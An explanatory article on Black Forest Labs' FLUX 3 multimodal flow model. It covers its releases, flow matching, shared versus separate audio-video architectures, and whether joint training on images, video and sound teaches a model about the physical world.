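# FLUX 3 and the case for one multimodal flow model as the basis of visual intelligence

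## What Black Forest Labs released, and how flow models work

FLUX 3 is an AI model that generates images, video and sound. Black Forest Labs, a German company that had until then released only image generators, announced it on 23 July 2026. The company trained a single network on images, video and audio together instead of building a separate generator for each. It also uses that network as the starting point for models that control robots.

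Black Forest Labs titled its *FLUX 3* announcement "Real World Models: Towards Multimodal Flow Models as the Backbone of Visual Intelligence". A flow model turns random noise into an image, a video clip or a sound through a series of small corrections. It is multimodal if it handles several modalities, or kinds of data, such as images, video, audio or robot actions. The backbone is the large shared network from which the company makes its specialised models. A world model predicts how a scene will develop and, in some uses, how it will respond to actions. "Visual intelligence" is the company's own phrase for "models that perceive, predict, and act across physical and digital environments".

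That title combines three claims that need different evidence. The first is that a single network can learn images, video and audio together and do all of them well. The second is that this shared network is better than a set of networks each trained on one modality. The third, and most ambitious, is that the result is a model of the world. A network could produce good pictures, clips and sound without any of them gaining from the others, and it could gain from the mixture and still model the movement of objects poorly. The company hedges a little by including "Towards" in the title and presenting FLUX 3 in the announcement as a checkpoint on the way to a larger goal.

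In July the company planned four product lines, all made from the same backbone. FLUX 3 Video would generate and edit video with sound, and FLUX 3 Image would do the same for still pictures, without the sound. Customers would use both through an API (an interface that lets their software send requests to the company's servers) or through private access to the weights, the numbers that training sets inside a network. FLUX 3 Action would predict robot movements, at first for selected partners, beginning with the Swiss firm mimic robotics. FLUX 3 Dev would be an open-weight version of the multimodal backbone, which anyone could download, and would cover video, audio, images and actions. VentureBeat's *Black Forest Labs launches FLUX 3* pointed out that this promise is much broader than earlier Dev releases, which handled only images.

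Black Forest Labs' accounts differ on whether the joint training included robot actions. The announcement lists images, video and audio, while the press release, *Black Forest Labs Unveils FLUX 3, A New Multimodal Frontier Model* (2026), adds action prediction. The company's companion post from the same day, *FLUX 3 x mimic* (2026), probably explains the difference. It describes a large training run in which the company added action prediction to a model that could already generate video, so actions seem to have come later than the other modalities, at least in that run.

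### The company and its earlier models

Black Forest Labs is based in Freiburg and San Francisco. Its founders include Andreas Blattmann, Patrick Esser and Robin Rombach, the chief executive. Before starting the company, they helped to create latent diffusion, which generates images in a compressed representation instead of pixel by pixel, and Stable Diffusion, the open image model that made the technique popular. The company launched publicly in August 2024 with a $31 million seed round led by Andreessen Horowitz, according to Move the Needle's *Black Forest Labs widens access to AI image generation* (2026). It has since raised more than $450 million, at a valuation of $3.25 billion. It employs about 100 people, a small staff for a company that competes in video with Google and ByteDance.

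Its first product, FLUX.1, turned text into images. The DeepLearning.AI article *Out of the Black Forest* lists three versions: a closed "pro" model that customers paid for by the image, a downloadable "dev" model with 12 billion parameters, or weights, for noncommercial use, and a "schnell" model of the same size, built for speed and released under a fully open licence. FLUX reached a wide audience through Grok, the chatbot on X, which used it. FLUX.2 followed in November 2025. Its open-weight version had 32 billion parameters and could both generate and edit images, using up to ten reference images.

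Neither generation made video or sound, though Move the Needle notes that video was on the company's roadmap from the start. In June 2026, five weeks before the launch, Rombach told G7 leaders that the company develops "world models", which he described as visual models that understand and simulate the physical world. He called language a compressed and ultimately limited representation of that world. Black Forest Labs published the speech as *Our co-founder and CEO urges G7 leaders to back open innovation* (2026).

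### Releases from July to December 2026

Black Forest Labs opened early access to FLUX 3 Video and FLUX 3 Action to approved applicants on 23 July. It made an initial version of the video model generally available on 4 August (Black Forest Labs, *FLUX 3 Video, Part 1*, 2026). This version generates clips of up to 20 seconds with sound, at 720p or, after upscaling, at 1080p. On 22 September, the company released an open-weight robot control model with 7 billion parameters, derived from the FLUX 3 backbone (Black Forest Labs, *FLUX 3 Action*, 2026). FLUX 3 Image came out at the start of October, followed on 15 October by an open-weight image model with 5.6 billion parameters (Black Forest Labs, *FLUX 3 Image Klein*, 2026). FLUX 3 Max, which the company presents alongside its video model, came out on 19 October. The most recent release is a faster image model, which the company announced on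 3 December (Black Forest Labs, *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image*, 2026).

As of early December 2026, there was no sign that Black Forest Labs had released FLUX 3 Dev. In November the company's website listed Max, Video, Image, Image Klein and Action under FLUX 3, but not Dev. When FLUX 3 launched, VentureBeat reported that the company had given no licence, parameter count or hardware requirements for Dev. In July the company promised to publish more technical details of its approach. It has since shared some in product posts, but there was no sign of a technical report on FLUX 3 as a whole.

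Without the backbone, the company's claims are harder to check. Outside researchers can already download two models derived from FLUX 3, but Image Klein generates only images, and Action is specialised for control. With the backbone, they could study what a single network has learned about pictures, motion and sound together. To test whether joint training beats separate training, they would also need similar networks, each trained on a single modality.

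### From pixels to tokens

Like FLUX.2, FLUX 3 uses flow matching, a training method in which a network learns the direction that turns random noise into data. In 2026, Black Forest Labs mainly changed the range of data and the scale of training. It also added Self-Flow, which gives the network an extra training task meant to improve its internal features.

A flow model of this kind works on compressed versions of images rather than on pixels. A colour image of 1024 by 1024 pixels consists of about 3.1 million numbers, many of them nearly redundant because neighbouring pixels tend to look alike. Engineers therefore first train an autoencoder, a network with an encoder that compresses the image into a much smaller code and a decoder that restores the image from that code. Training penalises differences between the restored image and the original. The flow network then learns from images the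 encoder has compressed. To make a new image, the flow network produces a new code and the decoder turns it into pixels. *Out of the Black Forest* describes FLUX.1 as removing noise in successive steps, after which a decoder renders the picture.

The flow network receives the code in small pieces called tokens. Suppose the encoder shrinks each side of a 1024-by-1024 image eightfold, to 128, and each token covers a two-by-two block of the result. These figures are typical of image generators, but the company may have chosen others for FLUX 3. The image then becomes a 64-by-64 grid of 4,096 tokens. The network is a transformer, the same general design as in language models, and in each layer every token can draw on information from every other. That makes about 17 million pairs per layer. Without the compression, one token per pixel would make more than a trillion pairs, which would require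 too much computation to be practical.

### The straight path between data and noise

Call the compressed version of a training image x_0. For each training example, the procedure draws a block of random numbers of the same size from a bell curve; call this noise x_1. It also picks a number t between 0 and 1, the noise level, and mixes the two:

x_t = (1 - t)x_0 + t x_1

At t = 0 the mixture is pure data and at t = 1 it is pure noise. In between it lies on the straight line that joins them. As t grows, the mixture moves along this line at a constant rate, and that rate is the velocity:

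velocity = x_1 - x_0

The network receives x_t and t, but not x_0 or x_1, and estimates the velocity. Training squares the difference between this estimate and the true velocity, then adjusts the weights to reduce that error. This repeats with new images, new noise and new values of t. In plain flow matching, one value of t applies to the whole input, and the squared error is the only training objective.

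For example, suppose the data is a single number, 2, the noise is -1 and t = 0.25. The mixture is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × (-1) = 1.25, and the velocity is -1 - 2 = -3. The velocity points from data towards noise, and the mixture is a quarter of the way along, so subtracting a quarter of the velocity recovers the original value: 1.25 - 0.25 × (-3) = 2.

### Why generation takes many steps

To generate something new, the model starts at t = 1 with fresh noise. It estimates a velocity, moves a short distance against it, and repeats this from the new point until t reaches 0. A single long step would be enough only if the first estimate were exactly right for one particular image. But the same noise could have been paired with any picture in the training set, so the estimate that minimizes squared error is an average over all the possibilities, and a single step would produce a blur.

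A toy example shows how smaller steps get around this. Its training data consist of only two values, 2 and -2, equally common, and the network has learned perfectly. Generation starts from the noise value -1. Both data values are still equally likely, so the network's best guess at the data is their average, 0, and its velocity is -1 - 0 = -1. One full step leads to -1 - (-1) = 0, which is neither data value. With two half-steps, the first leads to -0.5 at t = 0.5. A mixture of -0.5 at that noise level is about 98 per cent likely to have come from -2, so the network's guess is now about -1.93, and the second half-step lands there. With four steps the result is -2.00 to two decimal places.

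In a real model the early steps likewise settle the broad layout and the later ones fill in detail, because each step narrows down which images are still plausible. Different starting noise leads to a different image: a start at 1 instead of -1 would have ended at 2. More steps take more time, since each one requires another pass through the whole network. An implementer's page, Spacelike AI's *FLUX.2 [dev]*, shows a sample that took 28 steps. In timings that Black Forest Labs published, the base version of FLUX 3 Image Klein takes 50 steps, and a second version, which the company trained to use fewer, takes 16. On the fastest hardware in those timings, an Nvidia GB300, the base model takes 1.7 seconds per image and the 16-step version takes 0.55 seconds, so the time falls almost in proportion to the number of steps.

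A written prompt steers this process. A language network called a text encoder turns the words into features, which the flow network receives as an extra input at every step. Because the training images come with descriptions, the flow network learns to average only over images that fit the words. In the toy case, a prompt that meant "the positive value" would change the first velocity to -1 - 2 = -3, and a single full step from -1 would land on 2.

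### The same method for video and sound

The same arithmetic works for data other than pictures. Video and audio each need their own encoder, but both encoders produce a block of numbers that training can mix with noise in the same way. The Decoder's *Flux 3 generates videos with native audio up to 20 seconds long* describes FLUX 3 as one multimodal transformer with dedicated encoders and decoders for images, video, audio and actions. The encoders convert each modality into a shared internal form, and the decoders turn the results back into pictures, sound or movements.

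The modalities are very unequal in size, however. Black Forest Labs says audio makes up less than 0.5 per cent of the tokens in a 720p video with sound. FLUX 3's training was joint in that all the modalities shared one set of weights, but video prediction accounted for more than 95 per cent of the compute.

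## One shared model compared with separate image, video and audio generators

A developer can generate video with sound in roughly three ways: run a video generator and then a sound generator, link a video network and an audio network so that they generate together, or send video and audio tokens through a single network. All three produce a clip with a soundtrack, so it is hard to tell from the output which one was used. They differ in how much their parts share, which can include the weights, the features (the numbers a network computes from its input on the way to a result) or the generation process itself.

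Suppose a clip shows a wine glass slipping off a table and shattering at once when it hits a stone floor after 1.2 seconds. The picture and sound have to match in the timing and force of the impact, the material of the floor, and whether the glass bounces before it shatters.

### Separate generators in sequence

In the oldest arrangement, the video model generates every frame first, and a separate video-to-audio model then generates a soundtrack using those frames as fixed input. MMAudio works this way. Ho Kei Cheng and colleagues at the University of Illinois and Sony introduced it in 2024. It is also a flow model, guided by features from the frames and, optionally, by a text prompt. An extra module aligns those features with the audio frame by frame, so that if a glass hits the floor at 1.2 seconds, the crack comes at the same moment.

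The two models share no weights and run at different times. Only the finished video passes from the video model to the audio model. If the video model renders the impact badly, so that the glass sags apart over half a second with no clear moment of contact, the audio model has to fit a sound to that because it cannot change the video. The audio model also has to infer the material again from the pixels or the prompt, even though the video model may already have computed features that distinguish stone from painted wood. If the sound is generated first, the video model has to fit pictures to a sound it cannot change.

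This design takes little compute, though. The smallest MMAudio has 157 million parameters and generates eight seconds of audio in 1.23 seconds. It can add sound to filmed footage or the output of any video model. If the breaking glass sounds like a dropped plate, an editor can generate a new soundtrack without changing the picture. However, the second model can't start until the first has finished, and the developer has two models to maintain.

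MMAudio also uses the term "joint training", but there it means training the audio network on captioned sounds as well as on videos. The network outputs only audio.

### Two linked networks

Ovi (Chetwin Low and colleagues at Character.AI, 2025) and LTX-2 (Lightricks, 2026) generate video and sound at the same time. Each has one network for video and another for audio, connected at many layers by cross-attention, which lets the tokens in each network draw on information from the tokens in the other.

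In the glass example, both networks start from noise and take their steps together. After the first few steps, the video tokens might contain a vague downward movement and a scatter near the floor, while the audio tokens contain a quiet stretch followed by a burst. The exact timing isn't yet fixed in either. If the burst begins to form at 1.15 seconds, it can move the impact forward by about one frame, and a clearer impact can in turn shift the burst. The features of a stone floor can also shape the sound before the picture is finished.

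The networks exchange features and generate together, but each keeps its own weights, which makes it possible to build on existing models. Ovi starts from a trained video model and adds an audio network with an identical layout, trained from scratch on hundreds of thousands of hours of sound. The two networks then train together on video with sound. This last stage needs clips with matching picture and sound, and it adds a training run that the sequential design does not need.

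To run the model, a developer has to keep both networks in memory. Ovi's video and audio networks have about 5 billion parameters each. LTX-2, from Lightricks, has 14 billion for video and 5 billion for audio. The smaller audio network seems sensible given how few tokens sound takes up, but it still accounts for about a quarter of the model's parameters.

### One network for all the tokens

In the third design, the tokens of every modality enter the same network. Once the autoencoders have compressed the data, a small input layer for each modality turns its tokens into lists of numbers of equal length. The same weights then process a patch of the falling glass and a slice of its sound. Each token can also include its position in time, which lets the network match the sound at 1.2 seconds with the right frame.

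Information passes in both directions here too, and the amount of exchange need not differ from that in the linked design. Suppose a clip has 100,000 video tokens and 500 audio tokens, roughly the proportion in FLUX 3. In a single network the number of token pairs per layer is then

(100,000 + 500)² = 100,000² + 500² + 2 × 100,000 × 500

The first term on the right is the number of pairs within the video, the second is the number within the audio, and the last is the number between the two, in both directions. The total is about 10.1 billion, only 1 per cent more than for silent video. Two linked networks with cross-attention in every layer cover the same pairs.

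Ovi and a fully shared network differ in which weights change during training. In Ovi, training on sound adjusts the audio network, and what it learns reaches the video network only through the connections between them. In a fully shared network, correcting an error in the sound of breaking glass changes the same weights that generate the image of the glass, so features that represent a hard impact could serve both. Experiments are needed to show whether this hoped-for gain appears in practice.

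The same coupling also means that a change that helps one modality can harm another, so the developer has to decide how much each should count. Chefer, Esser and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off in *Self-Supervised Flow Matching for Scalable Multi-Modal Synthesis*, the paper from Black Forest Labs and MIT that introduced Self-Flow. They gave the training errors for images, video and audio separate weights and tried settings that favoured each modality in turn. Separate generators avoid this trade-off, and a developer can replace one without retraining the others, which a shared network does not allow.

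Extra computation is a smaller worry. Leaving images and sound out of FLUX 3's training would have saved less than 5 per cent of the compute, because video used almost all of it. Once trained, a shared network makes a clip with sound in one process and with one set of weights. It is wasteful for a single still picture, because the developer has to load and run a network that also holds what it learned about motion and sound.

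### Sharing weights without generating together

It is easy to assume that a network which handles both video and audio must have learned how they fit together. That depends on the training examples. Chefer and colleagues distinguish "mixed" training, in which one model learns several modalities, from "joint" generation, in which it produces several at once, such as a video and its soundtrack. (Their "mixed" training is what most descriptions of FLUX 3, including the company's, call joint training.)

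Their main mixed experiments used separate collections for each modality: 20 million captioned images, 6 million videos and a research dataset of music. A network trained on this mixture might process a video of a glass breaking in one example and a guitar track in the next. All three modalities would adjust the same weights and might help one another, but the network wouldn't learn what a breaking glass sounds like because the data never pairs the video with its sound. It would need paired clips to learn that, as Ovi and LTX-2 do. The researchers ran separate experiments on generating video and audio together.

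Weight sharing and simultaneous generation are independent choices. Ovi generates video and audio together using separate weights for each, while a mixed network can use the same weights for every modality and still generate only one at a time.

FLUX 3 does both, by the company's account. Black Forest Labs wrote in July that the model could also continue a clip from its existing picture and sound. In the example, a user could supply the first second, with the glass sliding and its foot scraping on the table, and the model would generate the picture and sound of the fall and crash. Its training must have included a good deal of video with original sound, though the company gives no figure. The video functions listed in July can start from text, images, keyframes or clips, but none makes pictures from sound alone, even though the exchange between picture and sound inside the network runs both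 ways.

### What Black Forest Labs has said about FLUX 3's design

Black Forest Labs calls FLUX 3 "one model, jointly trained across images, video and audio from the beginning", which suggests the third design. The phrase "from the beginning" rules out Ovi's approach, which adds an audio model to a finished video model. VentureBeat reported at launch that the company explicitly contrasted FLUX 3 with separate models assembled behind a common interface.

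Using the product cannot confirm this. Cloudflare's *FLUX 3 Video*, a guide for programmers who use the model through Cloudflare's servers, shows a single request that returns a clip with synchronised sound and includes a setting that turns audio generation on. A service that ran a video model and then MMAudio could offer the same request and setting. Good synchronisation would not be proof either, since all three designs aim for it.

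The details needed to settle it were not available at launch. *FLUX 3 Model Overview*, a community post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face and not a company document, advised readers to treat the encoders, the decoders and the layout of attention (the operation that lets tokens use information from one another) as undisclosed until documentation or weights appeared. The table compares the backbone with three related models about which more is known.

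| Model | Trained to generate | Parameters | Autoencoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2, open-weight version | Images | 32 billion | One, for images |
| Mixed research models of Chefer and colleagues | Images, video and music | About 625 million; 4 billion in a larger one | A different one for each modality |
| FLUX 3 Image Klein | Images | 5.6 billion | One, for images |
| FLUX 3 backbone | Images, video and audio | Undisclosed at launch | Undisclosed at launch |

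The Self-Flow research models are the best evidence about FLUX 3's backbone, because Black Forest Labs says that FLUX 3 builds on Self-Flow with far more compute and data. Chefer and colleagues used FLUX.2's transformer for images, video and audio. They compressed images with FLUX.2's autoencoder, video with the one from Alibaba's Wan2.2, and audio with the one from SongBloom, a song generator. We can reasonably infer that FLUX 3's transformer also descends from FLUX.2's. We don't know whether FLUX 3 uses the same autoencoders, since Black Forest Labs trains at a large enough scale that it could well have made its own.

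If images and video have different autoencoders, a photograph of broken glass and a video frame showing the same shards reach the network as different codes, and the network has to learn that they depict the same kind of thing. If one autoencoder handles both, it treats the photograph as a one-frame video, and the network starts with much of that connection already in place.

### How much of one network the modalities can share

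The term "one model" also doesn't specify how many of the weights are shared by every modality. The earlier FLUX models, for example, combine separate and shared weights. Black Forest Labs released FLUX.1 without official technical documentation, so Greenberg (2025) reconstructed its design from the source code in *Demystifying Flux Architecture*. In the first 19 layers, text and image tokens pass through separate weights and interact only in the attention step. In the remaining 38, the same weights process both. FLUX.2's code has 8 layers with separate weights and 48 with shared weights, so a larger proportion of its layers share weights.

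A model for video and sound could have the same structure, with separate weights for each modality in some layers and shared weights in the rest. If every layer had separate weights, the model would be very close to LTX-2, which its developers also present as one model. The second and third designs therefore differ in degree, and the phrase "unified architecture" in the FLUX 3 announcement could describe models that share very different amounts of their weights. The Self-Flow researchers used FLUX.2's transformer for all three modalities, so my best guess is that FLUX 3 shares weights heavily, but I am inferring this about a much larger product from small research models.

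NVIDIA's *Speed Up Image Generation with FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) describes Image Klein, whose weights anyone can download, as having a text encoder, a transformer and an autoencoder. The transformer first processes the text, the noisy image and any reference images in independent streams, then combines them through joint attention. This resembles the first kind of layer in FLUX.1 and suggests that the FLUX family still keeps some processing separate. Image Klein doesn't handle video or audio, so this evidence covers only text and images.

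Other parts of Image Klein reveal less about the backbone. Its text encoder is Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, an Alibaba model with about 4 billion parameters. The full FLUX 3 may well use a different encoder, because Black Forest Labs has changed encoders between versions before. According to Hugging Face's documentation page *Flux2*, the full FLUX.2 encodes prompts with a model from the French company Mistral, and the smaller FLUX.2 Klein uses an earlier Qwen model.

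The shared model does not cover language either. A separate text encoder, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, handles it. Black Forest Labs notes that Image Klein's 5.6 billion parameters exclude the encoder, so a user who runs the whole system needs nearly 10 billion. Alibaba trained Qwen3-VL on images as well as text, so if Image Klein gets the look of broken glass on stone right, that may be partly due to the encoder. Black Forest Labs says it aims to bring language prediction into the shared network in its next models.

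### What the specialised versions still have in common

Customers mostly use versions derived from the shared network, not the network itself. Someone who wants the clip of the glass uses FLUX 3 Video, and someone who wants a photograph of the shards uses FLUX 3 Image or Image Klein. FLUX 3 Max and FLUX 3 Action are other versions. Black Forest Labs announced its product lines as offshoots of one backbone, but once it trains two copies separately, an improvement in how one draws falling glass reaches the other only if the company transfers it. The image line already has its own version number, 3.1.

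The simplest form of specialisation is fine-tuning, in which a developer copies the trained weights and continues training on a narrower task. A short run usually preserves many of the original features, but a long one can overwrite them. If FLUX 3 Image was made this way, it could still contain features that the backbone learned from video, even though it produces only still images.

Image Klein's connection to the shared model is less certain. Black Forest Labs says that Image Klein "builds on FLUX 3's shared learnings across images, video and audio". The company may have copied the backbone's weights and removed some of them to make the network smaller. It may instead have trained a small network to imitate the outputs of a large one, without copying any weights. It could also have trained a new network with the same methods and some of the same data. The company calls one version of Image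 Klein "distilled", but this refers to its smaller number of generation steps, not to the size of the network. Image Klein would be a direct descendant of the shared model only if the company copied the backbone's weights.

The reason to specialise is that a dedicated image generator can need much less memory. At two bytes per weight, Image Klein's generator takes up 11.2 gigabytes, while the 32-billion-parameter FLUX.2 needs 64. A more compressed build of Klein runs on graphics cards with 8 gigabytes of memory. A company that sells pictures at a fraction of a cent or a few cents each has little reason to run a video model for each one.

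Researchers with access to the backbone could measure what survives in Image Klein by feeding both models the same noisy image and comparing their features layer by layer. They could also check whether the backbone keeps the modalities apart, a question raised in the community post on Hugging Face. If the backbone represents sound in features it never uses for pictures, an image model cut from it would lose nothing by dropping those features, but it would also have gained nothing from the audio.

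Specialisation also limits what Black Forest Labs' own evaluations can show about the shared model. The company ran its first image comparisons partway through training, before releasing a separate image product, so those results probably reflect something close to the shared model. Ratings of FLUX 3 Image, Image Klein or FLUX 3.1 Image reflect both the shared training and everything the company did afterwards.

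## The argument that images, video and sound teach one model about the same world

Black Forest Labs accepts the trade-offs of a shared network because it expects the modalities to teach one another. Black Forest Labs made the case in its launch announcement, and its companion post on mimic robotics extended the case to robots. The argument has five steps:

1. Images, video and audio are partial records of the same events, made by different sensors.
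2. Each record leaves out different things. A photograph shows how objects are arranged but not how they move. Video adds time. Sound can reveal the mechanics of a collision that a camera misses.
3. A network that trains on all of them can use each to narrow down the others, since a sound has to fit the impact that made it and a movement has to fit the mass of the object.
4. Video requires the most learning. A network cannot predict it well without picking up contact, weight, and cause and effect, because a mistake in any of them looks wrong.
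5. The resulting features describe the world and not just one medium, so other tasks can use them, including robot control.

Black Forest Labs has since applied the idea to particular products. In August, under the heading "Video Models Must be Reality Models", it used the idea to explain why FLUX 3's clips do not all look like cinema. In October, it made a more specific claim about Image Klein, saying that images contribute spatial detail, video adds motion and physical dynamics, audio adds information about events and interactions, and all three help the model make more realistic pictures. This is the boldest version of the argument because it means that audio helps improve pictures that have no motion or sound.

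### Two balls and a thud

Suppose a factory makes two balls that look exactly alike, one of solid steel and one of hollow plastic, in equal numbers. A photograph of one of them leaves the odds even. Now add the sound of the ball landing, a deep thud that the steel ball makes 90 per cent of the time and the plastic ball 10 per cent. The thud is nine times likelier from the heavy ball, so the odds go from 1:1 to 9:1:

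P(heavy | thud) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

The company is right so far. The two records lose different information, so together they contain almost enough to answer a question that can't be answered from the picture alone.

But this conclusion applies only to a ball whose sound is available. Without the thud, the probability goes back to 0.5, no matter how many thuds the training data contained, because nothing in the photograph distinguishes the balls. Training on sound can improve silent pictures only if the pictures contain a clue that the network would otherwise miss.

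A video might hold a clue to the steel ball's weight, perhaps a slightly lower bounce that shows up as a difference of a few pixels among moving shadows and reflections. A network that trains on silent clips gains little from picking up that difference, and it may need a great many clips to connect the low bounce with, say, the way the same ball later knocks over a bottle. With sound, each thud works almost like a label for weight, and the low bounce immediately helps the network predict the thud. The network might then need far fewer clips to learn that the bounce, the thud and the fallen bottle go together.

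### What a video-only model could learn anyway

Write v for a video and a for its soundtrack. The probability of the pair is the probability of the video times the probability of the soundtrack given that video. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

log p(v, a) = log p(v) + log p(a | v)

A model of video with sound has to learn both terms, but a model trained only on silent clips can also learn the first, which concerns video alone. With unlimited clips, enough capacity and perfect training, the silent-clip model would reach the true p(v), and no model can predict silent video better than that. Under these conditions, adding sound improves only the second term, the ability to generate sound that fits the video. In the ball example, the network would learn that a thud follows half of the landings, but the pictures it generates would not change.

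Flow matching minimises a squared error and does not maximise these logarithms directly, but the conclusion still holds because a perfectly trained flow model also reproduces the distribution of its training data.

Any benefit to the picture must therefore come in one of two ways. When data is scarce, sound can act as a hint, as the thud does. Or, of two networks that predict video equally well, one may have internal features that other tasks can use more easily. The true p(v) determines what a perfect model generates, but many different sets of features could produce the same distribution.

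Black Forest Labs trained FLUX 3 on tens of millions of hours of general video, plus hundreds of thousands of hours focused on people and robots handling objects. For common sights, such as a person walking down a street, that is probably enough video that sound adds little. If sound helps the picture at all, it should help with rare events.

Still images fit into the same scheme, since the first term splits again:

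log p(v) = log p(first frame) + log p(later frames | first frame)

Photographs supply extra examples of what things look like, and they are far easier to collect than video clips. Chefer and colleagues trained their image-only models on 20 million pictures and their mixed models on the full collection of 200 million, compared with 6 million videos. A network can learn from photographs what an unusual object looks like, and from videos of similar objects how it is likely to move. This makes the case for combining images with video fairly strong, but the case for adding sound is harder to make.

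### How much sound can teach about sight

Video took over 95 per cent of FLUX 3's training compute. Audio makes up under 0.5 per cent of the tokens in a 720p clip, so if every token counted equally, fewer than one in 200 of the errors used to adjust the network would come from the soundtrack. Audio's share falls at higher resolutions because only the picture needs more tokens. Chefer and colleagues used small clips of 45 frames, with about 3,000 video tokens and 48 audio tokens. Audio was about 1.6 per cent of the total, more than three times its share in FLUX 3's 720p clips.

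Token counts are a poor measure of information, though. Before the thud, the ball's two possible weights are equally likely, which is one bit of uncertainty. Afterwards, about 0.47 bits remain. A few audio tokens have removed about half a bit of uncertainty that 100,000 video tokens might not have reduced at all. Most video tokens are also largely predictable from their neighbours, since one frame looks much like the next.

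A developer can also give sound more influence than its share of the training data would suggest by weighting audio errors more heavily. In the mixed experiments of Chefer and colleagues, 13 per cent of the training batches were audio, while the weight on audio errors ranged from 0.24 to 0.73 of the total across the three modalities. Black Forest Labs has not published the equivalent settings for FLUX 3.

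There are other reasons to expect a modest effect. Much of the sound in ordinary video is speech or music, which has little to do with the weight of anything in the picture. FLUX models also train on written descriptions. If the caption mentions a steel ball, the network already has the information the thud would have supplied.

The company describes the role of sound in two ways. The launch announcement says audio reveals causal relationships that "vision alone cannot detect", which suggests that the network learns something about the visual world from sound. The companion post calls audio "the easy modality" because once the network understands video, which is the hard part, it learns which sounds go with which events. This corresponds to the term log p(a | v), where knowledge of the video helps predict the sound. Both accounts could be true, but only the first would make FLUX 3's silent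 pictures better, and the compute figures fit the second better.

One experiment by Chefer and colleagues comes close to a test. They trained networks to generate video and audio together, starting some from a mixed model and others from a video-only model. The networks that started from the mixed model generated better video. However, the mixed model's training data included the extra images, and its only audio was unpaired music, so the images are the more likely cause of the gain.

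### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) makes a more general version of this argument. It proposes that neural networks trained on different data, for different purposes and in different modalities converge on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of things. On this view, images and texts are shadows of the same events, and larger networks recover more of those events.

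The researchers, all at MIT, gave vision models pictures from Wikipedia and gave language models the captions. They then checked whether the two kinds of model agreed on which items were alike. For each item they listed its nearest neighbours in the vision model's features and in the language model's, and measured how far the lists overlapped. Language models that were better at predicting text overlapped more with vision models, although neither had trained on the other's data in most cases. (The exception was CLIP, a family of vision models that learn from captions.)

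The overlap was still small, with a top score of about 0.16 out of a possible 1. At that score, two models' lists of ten neighbours have about 1.6 in common, roughly sixteen times the 0.1 expected by chance among 1,024 items. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining disagreement is noise or a real difference.

They also offer a mathematical argument. It starts from a quantity called pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two events occur close together than they would by chance:

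PMI(x, y) = log [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

If a camera gave every kind of event its own distinct picture and a microphone gave every kind its own distinct sound, counting how often two pictures occur together would give the same numbers as counting how often the matching sounds do. Huh and colleagues show that certain networks, trained to tell observations that occurred close together from those that did not, learn features whose similarities equal these numbers, up to a constant. A network trained only on the pictures and one trained only on the sounds would therefore learn the same similarities. The proof does not cover flow models, which are trained on a different task.

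The example of the two balls violates the proof's main condition, because the camera records the same picture of both. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their proof strictly holds only when observations lose no information, but the company's argument starts from the premise that every modality loses some. If nothing were lost, the thud would add no information about the ball beyond what was in the picture, and sound would help the network only as a source of more examples.

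Huh and colleagues suggest a middle position, that two modalities lead to similar features only up to a limit set by the information they share. In a small test, more detailed captions did bring language models closer to vision models. Huh and colleagues also argue that the best vision model should be trained on text as well as images, which is close to what Black Forest Labs does. They suggest that the main advantage of data that spans modalities may be that a network needs fewer examples. The equation for video and sound also allows for this benefit.

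However, the hypothesis supports designs like Ovi, which links a video network and an audio network, as much as it supports a shared network like FLUX 3. Huh and colleagues mostly compared networks trained separately. If separate networks converge anyway, a developer can link them easily, and the paper cites work in which a single linear layer was enough to connect a vision model to a language model.

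### What survives of the convergence

Part of the reported convergence came from the way researchers measured it. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that networks with more features per layer, or more layers to compare, get higher similarity scores even when their features are unrelated. To correct for this, they shuffled the pairs so that each picture went with the wrong caption, measured the similarity that remained, and counted only scores above that level.

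They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 under a widely used measure that compares the whole layout of the features at once, but stayed near 0.85 under a measure based on nearest neighbours. The researchers found the same pattern for video and language models, although only the larger video models showed a clear trend. They conclude that networks are becoming more alike in which items they place near each other, but not in how far apart they place them.

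Placing similar items near each other would be enough for the networks to match the sound of breaking glass with a picture of it, but it would not show that they have a shared representation of mass or force, which depends on amounts as well as similarity.

Other critics question what the networks converge on. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks trained on different modalities come to resemble each other, but argues that their features cannot converge on a statistical model of events, because such a model is not a representation. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but leaves open what the networks converge on, since features depend on the input data as well as on the model. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) separates the modest claim that models come to share statistics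 about whatever produces their data from the stronger claim that they recover the structure of reality. It warns that some of the agreement could be spurious correlation.

Black Forest Labs needs only the modest reading to be true for its products to be useful. Features that capture how falling objects usually look and sound can help an editor or a robot whether or not they represent reality in any deeper sense. The company's phrase "evidence about one underlying reality" suggests the stronger reading, which none of this work establishes.

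### Whether predicting video teaches physics

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, spent about ten years trying to get networks to predict video, hoping they would learn how the world works. He still thinks a machine should learn by prediction, but he now rejects generating the video itself. In *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026) said that a world model should not be a world simulator, a digital twin, a generative model or a video generation system.

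Most of what happens in a video is unpredictable. In the interview *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its temperature and volume without tracking individual molecules. In LeCun's view, science works by finding descriptions that leave out the details nobody can predict. When a wine glass hits a stone floor, no model can predict where each shard will go. A video generator still has to generate a path for every visible shard, while someone deciding whether to catch the glass only needs to know that it will shatter.

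LeCun's alternative is called a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network, the encoder, turns the input into features, and a second predicts the features of whatever is missing or comes next. Training measures the error between features rather than between pictures, so the encoder can discard details that are hard to predict. But if it produces the same output for every input, the features are trivial to predict and carry no information about the input. JEPA researchers have to add rules to prevent this collapse.

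FLUX 3 predicts compressed codes and not raw pixels, but those codes must still keep the visible details of the shards, predictable or not.

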